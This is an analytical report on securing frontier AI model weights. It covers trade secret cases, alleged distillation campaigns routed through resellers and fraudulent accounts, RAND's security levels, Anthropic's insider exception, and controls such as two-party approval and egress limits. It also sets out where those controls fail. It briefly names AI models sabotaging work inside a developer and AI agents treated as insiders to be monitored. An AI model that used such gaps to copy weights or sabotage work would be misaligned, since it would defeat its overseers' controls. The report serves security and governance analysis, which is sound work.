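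Ding's punishment is a poor guide to what a court would impose for stealing a frontier model. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling Ding's thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and a judge might punish a planned theft of weights more severely. The case shows that a jury can convict an insider of stealing AI secrets even when the defence says that nobody used them. It also suggests that espionage, the charge closest to the national-security argument for guarding weights, is hard to prove even against someone who was starting a company in China.

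### A departing engineer remembers the recipe

Now suppose the engineer takes no files but remembers the proportions of the developer's training data mixture, the order of the training stages, and the changes that stopped a large run from failing. The engineer joins a competitor and uses all of it.

Relying on memory is not a complete defence. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, information an employee memorised can be a trade secret if it meets the three conditions, but employees are free to take their personal skills with them. An exact schedule of settings that the developer found through months of expensive experiments could therefore qualify, while a good sense of which experiments are worth running could not. Most of what a senior researcher knows lies between the two, and courts are unlikely to draw the line consistently.

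A developer can't simply keep a departing engineer from taking a new job. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can restrict someone's employment only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

xAI has tested how far a developer can get when its staff leave for a competitor. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. Because xAI alleged copying, its claim against Li is closer to the checkpoint case than to the remembered recipe.

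In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI had hired away employees to get xAI's source code and its knowledge of running data centres. OpenAI responded in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or even knew about the secrets. Lin agreed in February 2026, remarking that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent" (Brittain, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026).

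xAI tried again in March, and Lin dismissed the new complaint in June without allowing another. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The rulings leave open whether any former employee took something, and they didn't decide xAI's separate suit against Li. But they make it hard to hold a company liable just because it hired a competitor's staff and asked them ordinary interview questions.

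Even a well-pleaded claim would be hard to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes the difficulty xAI would have in showing that OpenAI had used a stolen secret. A finished model's weights don't record how it was trained, so the plaintiff would need the competitor's training code, settings and experiment logs, which a court might order the competitor to hand over in confidence. Those records could also clear the competitor, because independent discovery is lawful and laboratories working on similar problems often find similar solutions. A company that hires from its rivals therefore has a reason to keep dated notes of its experiments.

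These three cases concerned hardware designs, source code and know-how, as one might expect if those are the assets employees can most easily take. None was about weights themselves, so lawyers who argue that weights are well protected have to rely on the statute and on cases about other assets.

### A rival distils the model

In the third version of the example, a competitor opens accounts, sends the company's model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Nobody inside the company does anything wrong. The competitor's model has different weights and may have a different architecture.

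The competitor has a good defence to a trade secret claim. The developer sold those answers to customers, so it can hardly call each one a secret, and reverse engineering is lawful. It is also unclear what information the competitor took. The ability to write good code is valuable but not obviously "information" in the way a file or a formula is.

The developer's reply depends on how the competitor got the answers. The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, and opening thousands of accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. There is also some precedent for treating bulk collection differently from ordinary use. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The developer's claim is probably strongest where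 the competitor uses trickery to extract text that the developer hides, such as the model's step-by-step reasoning.

The line between studying a model's outputs and taking its weights isn't always clear. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered an entire layer of two small OpenAI models through the API for under $20. That is far less than a whole frontier model, but a developer could argue that it amounts to acquiring part of the trade secret.

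A breach of contract claim is simpler, because developers' terms of use commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce all such terms, particularly those that restrict competition. They argue that if copyright protects neither the weights nor the outputs, it is unclear what the developer is licensing. A developer would also have to collect damages from a company that may have no assets in the United States.

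This legal uncertainty underlies a dispute that had become diplomatic by autumn 2026. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but describes these campaigns as violating the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. In April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

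By July, American officials were accusing Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

The US government's most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round regional restrictions, switched routes when one was blocked, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. In discussing Kimi K3, the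 agencies said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Like Anthropic, the agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique and referred to breaches of terms of use. They said the companies extracted "functionalities and capabilities", which are not the same as weights.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have got the dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence. Neither problem refutes the main accusation, which broadly agrees with what Anthropic had reported from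 its own records. But the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not a supplement to it, is much harder to establish from a count of queries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI sector relies on distillation.

The Chinese government has answered the allegations but, as far as is publicly known, the six companies have not. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, and the ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said that the allegations had no legal basis and that American companies also distil models, and it threatened countermeasures if the US acted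 against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The charge of a double standard has some force, because American developers are themselves defending lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their training material (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

Because the law is so unsettled, the agencies mainly recommended technical defences. They advised developers to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another and with cloud companies, and subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had already doubted in May that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. Altering responses could also harm independent science. A researcher who sends a model a hundred thousand test questions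 can look much like a distiller, and if the developer quietly degrades the answers, the researcher will unknowingly publish wrong results.

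## Which thieves and insiders developers promise to stop

A developer can easily keep out a hobbyist with a downloaded hacking tool, but it may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service that badly wants a particular model. Each company therefore has to decide which thieves its security should stop, and the main frontier developers have published at least part of their answer. Google and Anthropic refer to a scale that RAND published in 2024. Companies that are specific about their own employees tend to promise the least protection against those who already work with the weights.

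### RAND's five levels

RAND ranks attacks by the resources and skill behind them, in five categories from OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes the requirements of all the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and better hackers who try the same trick on everyone |
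| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The strongest states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

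These categories describe operations, and the same attacker can appear in more than one. An intelligence agency falls under SL4 when it treats a developer as one of a hundred targets, and under SL5 when its government makes that developer's model a priority. To choose a level, a company therefore has to identify its likely attackers and guess how much they want the model. They will probably want it more as it becomes more capable.

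The scale is based on expert judgement. After defining the categories of attacker, RAND collected 38 methods of gaining access to weights, in nine groups that range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It kept a method if it found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, or if enough experts vouched for it. The experts then estimated, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5, how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters scored above 1, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

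Each score describes a single operation, so it understates the danger to a company that many groups are attacking. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each attempt has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%.

The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND reports something like the centre of these opinions, so it is safer to treat SL4 and SL5 as informed proposals than as tested thresholds. RAND describes its lists of defences as a starting point, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. In 2024 it thought nobody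 could yet reach SL5.

### Where insiders come in

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders. RAND leaves them out of the attacks that an SL2 system should stop, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company that encrypts its weights, guards its data centres, patches its software promptly and meets SL2 in full might still be unable to stop an engineer with legitimate access from leaving with a copy.

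RAND groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A hacker who steals an engineer's login or takes over the engineer's laptop can do much of what the engineer can, so a company that can't stop its own engineers from copying the weights will struggle to stop a competent criminal group.

An insider who works for a foreign state is harder to stop, and SL3 may not be enough, because such a person combines an employee's access with an intelligence agency's tools and advice. Human intelligence, one of RAND's nine categories of attack, includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. At SL4, RAND adds a more advanced insider-threat programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors and others with influence over the company.

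The 32 experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, although only two of them specialized in insider threats. They disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Any promise about insiders depends heavily on this number, which developers rarely publish.

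### Anthropic's exception for people with access

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is unusually specific about which insiders the company promises to stop, so it shows the limits of such a promise most clearly. The policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. Until February 2026, it set out future safeguards as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's SLs. It required ASL-3 security for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

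Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines ASL-3 security as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related work to meet the standard.

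A footnote limits the promise about employees. Before version 2.2, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 it widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them, and to all state-compromised insiders, whatever their skill. It still promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk.

The footnote gives "basic" and "sophisticated" unusual meanings. A basic insider is someone with neither permanent nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider is someone who has that access or can request it. The definitions depend on access rather than skill, so an expert hacker in the sales department would count as basic, and a careless new engineer who can ask for an hour's access would count as sophisticated. Anthropic's promise no longer covered the employees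 best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic (2026) calls this change "a minor revision" in its policy's changelog, which also gives the reasons. Anthropic thought the danger from a model that could help make weapons came from large numbers of people using it without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal a model, so in Anthropic's view they made little difference to the risk. With a model that could replace a junior researcher, the company worried mainly that the model would sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

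Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this the company's first deployment under the new standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the change might not be small. Anthropic hadn't explained what counted as a system that processes weights. Greenblatt guessed that if the phrase covered everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff.

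Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could make the exception and still keep the rest of the promise, because criminal groups typically hack an insider and use that person's access. The late change made him suspect that Anthropic had not been meeting its earlier standard, though he listed ways it might have been. He added that other companies' commitments were worse.

Anthropic's reasoning about jailbreaks is plausible, since a jailbreak can spread to thousands of users in a day, while a thief may keep a stolen file private. The argument from the small number of capable employees is weaker, because only one of them needs to post the weights online. The risk depends on how likely a single theft is and whether the thief would publish the weights, and the number of possible thieves is not enough to determine either.

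People inside and outside Anthropic later disagreed about how to read the footnote. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams without excluding those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run its models. He thought that such a team, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines.

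An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was out of scope, because people at a cloud provider with authorised access to the weights were insiders too. Habryka answered that this reading could count 2,000 to 3,000 people as insiders, when most readers would have assumed 50 to 100. The employee didn't believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access. But the employee had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, and even after asking colleagues could not explain why the policy referred to systems that process the weights.

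Another reply defended the cloud companies' security. Amazon, for example, designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot reach a customer's data. If that design works as described, Habryka's scenario is much less likely than the policy's wording allows for. The design doesn't settle which people the promise covered, and Anthropic's employee offered to push for clearer wording in the next version.

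### What Anthropic promises now

The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped the definitions. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks developers to make a strong argument that they have contained the risk.

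For weapons-capable models, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections. It built those protections under a standard that did not cover theft by employees with access to systems that handle weights, so in practice that exception presumably still applies.

The industry recommendations go much further. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, along with controls that prevent even malicious insiders with the highest level of access from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. These controls would cover misuse of models inside the company as well as theft, and Anthropic names the chief executive among the people they should restrain. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats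 and worrying behaviour by insiders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July and still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), keeps this division and the same recommendation about insiders. Both versions include AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor. Developers' own AI agents now write code, run experiments and use internal tools much as employees do, so companies have to count them as possible insiders.

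*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. The institute also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In 2025 a critic could compare Anthropic's security against weight theft with a list of attackers it had promised to stop, as Habryka did. The new policy makes that comparison much harder, because the demanding language is now in the recommendations.

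### What the other developers promise

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that say something about protecting weights, but they don't use a common standard.

| Developer | Framework | Protection it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | About SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for those that automate it |
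| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A "High" standard based on principles such as layered defences, restricted access and audits |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | At "high" risk, access for a core research team only; at "critical" risk, access for a few experts and protection against theft as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Enough to stop a motivated non-state thief |

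Google's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. When a model could help someone build a weapon, the framework asks for SL2, which covers professional hackers but not insiders. Taken literally, it doesn't ask for protection against Google's own engineers in that case, though Google may well do more in practice. Like Anthropic, Google presents the higher levels as recommendations for the whole field and argues that they achieve much less if only one company adopts them.

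xAI's promise sounds modest but may be broader than Anthropic's, because a disgruntled engineer is also a motivated non-state thief. It is unclear whether xAI meant to include its own staff, though it had reason to think about them, since it published the framework in the same month that it sued Xuechen Li.

OpenAI lists kinds of protection without saying which attackers they should stop. This lets the company adapt, but an outsider couldn't easily tell whether a particular theft meant OpenAI had broken its promise. Meta mainly limits how many people have access, which is close to what some of RAND's experts wanted.

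In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The elements most often missing included numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear thresholds for pausing development. The grades cover risk management in general, so they are weak evidence of which company's weights are safest. The graders assessed what companies had written and did not test anyone's security. They also finished before Anthropic rewrote its framework.

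### The public record of leaks

The known cases give some idea of which thieves have succeeded so far. The list below includes breaches in which someone took, or allegedly tried to take, confidential information about AI other than model weights.

- In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images. Its source code and the weights of its image models soon appeared online.
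- In 2022 and 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied documents about the company's AI hardware and software.
- In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.
- In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on the message board 4chan, about a week after Meta began giving them to researchers who applied for access.
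- In January 2024, the weights of a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access, and said that the file was a compressed copy of an old model.
- In 2025, according to xAI's lawsuit, Li took confidential files from the company.
- In 2026, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, prosecutors charged a former engineer on OpenAI's product team with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The device was allegedly wrapped in toilet paper behind a television.

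Three of these seven cases involve developers' own employees. A jury has convicted Ding, and the other two cases are allegations. None of the three is known to have involved a frontier model's weights. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors say the former engineer wanted to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology. They also argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", and a court ordered him to stay in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). Such ties may have made him more likely to flee, but they are not evidence that he worked for a government.

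Weights got out in three cases. In two of them, LLaMA and the Mistral model, the developer had already given copies to other people, so the leakers didn't have to get past its own defences. They could loosely be called insiders, since they or their employers probably had permission to hold the files, but a better insider-threat programme at Meta or Mistral would not have caught them. The third case, NovelAI, is the one clear theft of weights from a developer's own systems. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, so they either missed the NovelAI case or did not count it, perhaps because the company was far from the frontier.

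The public record suggests that insiders do take AI companies' secrets, but that sharing weights with outside partners has so far exposed more weights than any proven theft by staff. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers saw the case as a reason to tighten controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls make sense for conversations and documents, but the case is much weaker evidence about weights, because a hidden microphone can't copy them.

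RAND warns against taking comfort from a record like this. Most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting detected attacks would therefore systematically understate how often advanced ones happen.

Two of the cases above support the warning, because they show that a company may fail to notice a theft or may keep quiet about one it notices. Google found Ding's main uploads more than a year after they began. OpenAI told its staff about the forum breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no connection to a foreign government. The public found out from The New York Times in July 2024.

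The warning matters more for some thieves than for others. Someone who steals weights as a protest or to show off will probably publish them, as happened with LLaMA, so the theft will become known. A long period without such a leak is therefore evidence that these thieves rarely succeed. A state or a competitor would use the stolen model quietly, so the lack of public cases is hardly any evidence about them. But the warning is not evidence that secret thefts have happened, or of how many. People who cite it to support a particular estimate of the danger are relying on the judgement of experts whose evidence is classified or confidential.

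### Why outsiders can rarely check

People outside a company can't easily test its promise to stop a given class of thief. Users can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not who has access to its weights. A lack of known thefts is only weak evidence of good security, because a company with poor security may have been lucky.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it would plan audits of its security, including independent tests by expert attackers, and share the findings with management, but it did not promise to make them public. Under version 3.4, it commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but the reviewers do not judge the results. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports that describe its safeguards, and in some circumstances it will have outsiders review them. GovAI considers the reports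 valuable for transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of a company's defences, or of the gaps an audit found, would help attackers. But the dispute over Anthropic's footnote was mostly about much less sensitive facts. Greenblatt wanted to know roughly how many employees the exception covered, what had prompted the change, and why Anthropic believed it had complied with the earlier wording. A company could answer the first question with a rounded number, which would help the public understand the promise far more than it would help a thief get in.

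## Technical limits on access to the weights

Some of a developer's staff need a model's weights to do their jobs, so the developer can't simply lock the file away. To limit copying, it can require staff to request access each time, restrict what they can do with the weights once approved, and cap how much data leaves the machines that store them. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 security describes some controls of this kind, as part of a programme of more than 100 new security controls. The most detailed public descriptions of the others are in RAND's lists of defences and a 2026 draft standard for the highest security level.

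The weights behind a publicly available product can be as sensitive as those of a restricted model. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's publicly available Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation. Fable 5 has broader protection from classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Someone who stole the weights from Fable 5's servers would not need to take the classifiers, so Anthropic has to guard the servers for both models equally well.

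### One engineer's request

RAND advises companies aiming for SL3 to keep weights in a small number of centrally managed places and not to let staff make their own copies, since a company can't guard copies it doesn't know about. Anthropic has technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. An Anthropic engineer who needs to load a model's weights to find out why a server is producing garbled answers won't find them on a laptop or a shared drive.

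The engineer must use a computer that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved, and that runs only software on an approved list. Logging in requires a physical security key. The key works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could reuse.

Next, the engineer writes down why they need the weights, and a second employee has to approve the request, a control that security specialists call two-party authorisation. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. Anthropic has publicly supported two-party authorisation since 2023, when it discussed the idea in *Frontier Model Security*.

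In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that listed ten notable controls on weights, some of which its 2025 report had not described in detail. People with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Central logs record activity, and software searches them for unusual patterns.

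Most of these steps are better at stopping someone who impersonates an engineer than at stopping the engineer. A hacker with a stolen password still lacks the key, the approved computer and the right network, while a dishonest engineer has all three and can probably give a good reason for the request. Stopping that engineer depends on the colleague who approves the request and the people who read the logs. Logs help only if someone reads them in time, and nobody at Google did in Linwei Ding's case.

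How much protection a second approver adds depends on how carefully they review each request. Anthropic's risk report gives discouraging evidence from a different setting. The company's coding agent usually has to ask the employee using it before running a command that isn't on a pre-approved list. Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, and thought this was probably because almost every command is harmless, so people stop being careful. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and more serious, so approvers may take more care. But engineers on the same team who approve each other's requests several times a day could easily become careless too. Outsiders could judge the control better if companies published how often approvers refuse requests.

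Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls would stop the engineer in this example. The February report still excludes "sophisticated insiders", such as this engineer, from the promise, but it gives a new reason. Anthropic had argued that such people add little to the risk. Its new explanation is more candid and more worrying: defending against them, and against the most capable states, requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

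The controls also don't cover people who misuse a model without touching its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. They had this access for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it and shut them out within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and two-party authorisation for the weights file could not have prevented this unauthorised black-box access.

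### Using the weights without being able to copy them

If an engineer's permission lets them read the weights file, the company is relying on their honesty until the session ends. RAND therefore recommends that companies at SL3 stop giving even authorised users direct access to the weights, except in a sealed room. It suggests three alternatives, at least one of which should protect each copy of the weights.

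One limit is to let engineers call only a short list of functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, a function might accept text and return only the model's output. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers might get two functions. The first runs the model forward on an input and returns the final layer's result. The second takes the error signal for that layer and works backwards to the signal for the input. Researchers can then experiment with training without seeing the weights. The security team has to consider what thousands of calls could reveal together, which is much harder than checking that one call doesn't return the weight file.

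Researchers often can't say in advance which functions they will need. RAND proposes letting them upload any code to a server that holds the weights. The code could read every weight, but the server would return results so slowly that the code couldn't send many of them out.

For the most flexible work, people can use the weights freely in an isolated room, on a computer with no network connection and no working ports, while guards make sure that nobody carries storage devices in or out. This assumes that people can't take much away in their heads or on paper. RAND warns that it may become harder to be sure nobody is carrying some kind of digital technology. The arrangement is also expensive and hard to extend to many people.

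RAND concedes that many existing ways of working meet none of these conditions, because they give the user the full weights. These include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). A company that adopted the rules would have to rebuild its tools, and its own scientists would be affected first.

### How many people should have access

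A rough calculation shows why RAND's experts argued over cutting access to the low tens. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of stealing the weights or letting someone else steal them. With 20 people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 100 people it is about 10%, and with 2,000 it is 86%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and nobody has good data to replace it, which is partly why the experts could not settle the argument.

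RAND's compromise is to set a different limit for each type of access. It suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run arbitrary code with capped output, at most 50 to use the weights directly in an isolated room, and at most 20 to copy them. Making full copies, for a new data centre for instance, would require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to give approval each time and agree in advance how many copies to make.

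The ceilings come from expert judgement, and there is no particular reason to choose 20 over 30. But the approach is sensible because it partly resolves the disagreement over how far to cut access. As RAND notes, experts who called a drastic cut infeasible were worried that researchers couldn't do their work, and a researcher using a restricted interface can do much of that work while posing less risk. RAND would still have to persuade those who think the low tens should be the limit for everyone.

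### What an output limit achieves

An egress limit caps how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time. It exploits the size of the weights file, since a terabyte takes a long time to send through a narrow connection. Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary and experimental in 2025. It hoped eventually to make them so tight that a thief who had already broken into its systems would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and how. The February 2026 report lists the limits among the notable controls but gives no rate, and claims only that they make a large transfer slower and easier to detect.

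RAND does give example rates. Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, on a server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour. The time needed to send out a complete copy is the size divided by the rate:

T = 10¹² ÷ 400,000 = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

(RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits a second, but 400 kilobytes an hour is about 111 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, a second.)

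That estimate overstates the protection, because a thief could use a copy with rounded weights, and even part of a copy might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's full size. Copying that much would take about 28 years, which is still far longer than anyone would wait for a model.

RAND's other example is much weaker. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each get a monthly quota of one gigabyte, across perhaps 50 accounts. If all of them used their full quota, 600 gigabytes a year would leave the server. That is 60 times the total cap RAND gives as an example, which is 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for this model.

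| Limit | Most that can leave in a year | Time to move 1 TB | Time to move 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 28 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (SL3 example) | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| One researcher with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4 example) | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
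| 50 GB a month (SL5 example) | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

A quota of this size protects well against one dishonest researcher, who would need eight years to take even the useful tenth, but poorly against a group or an intruder who has taken over many accounts. Open-weight models catch up so quickly that a theft taking much longer than a year gains the thief little. Eight researchers using their full quotas could take about 100 gigabytes in a year, so on these figures the quotas stop being safe when around eight accounts are used together.

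The remedy is to enforce a limit on total output as well as the individual quotas. RAND recommends limiting aggregate output, and 600 gigabytes a year would be within 1% of the model's size only if the model were at least 60 terabytes, nearly forty times the size of Kimi K3. If the 50 researchers shared ten gigabytes a year equally, each would get about 17 megabytes a month. That is enough for almost three million words of text, so anyone who only needs test scores or sample answers would hardly notice the limit. But recording the activity inside a network produces thousands of numbers for every token, so the limit would restrict interpretability researchers the most. Most people wouldn't use their whole share, and a company could let them draw on a common pool.

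The experts RAND consulted disagreed as sharply about rate limits as about headcounts. Some thought limits extremely useful and compatible with nearly all legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Judging by the arithmetic, both can be right about different jobs. A tight cap barely hinders work on a system that returns short answers, but on a system that has to return large files, a cap either gets in the way or is too loose to protect much.

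### Protecting weights inside the chip

Encryption protects weights on disk or in transit between data centres, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by making the chip a trusted execution environment, which is isolated from the rest of the machine.

The chip's manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the hardware. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs the fingerprint with that key. The developer's system checks the signature and the fingerprint, and sends the encrypted weights only if they confirm that the chip is genuine and running approved code. The chip then decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer can't read, runs the model and sends out only the answer. If every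 step works, even an administrator with full control of the server can't see the weights.

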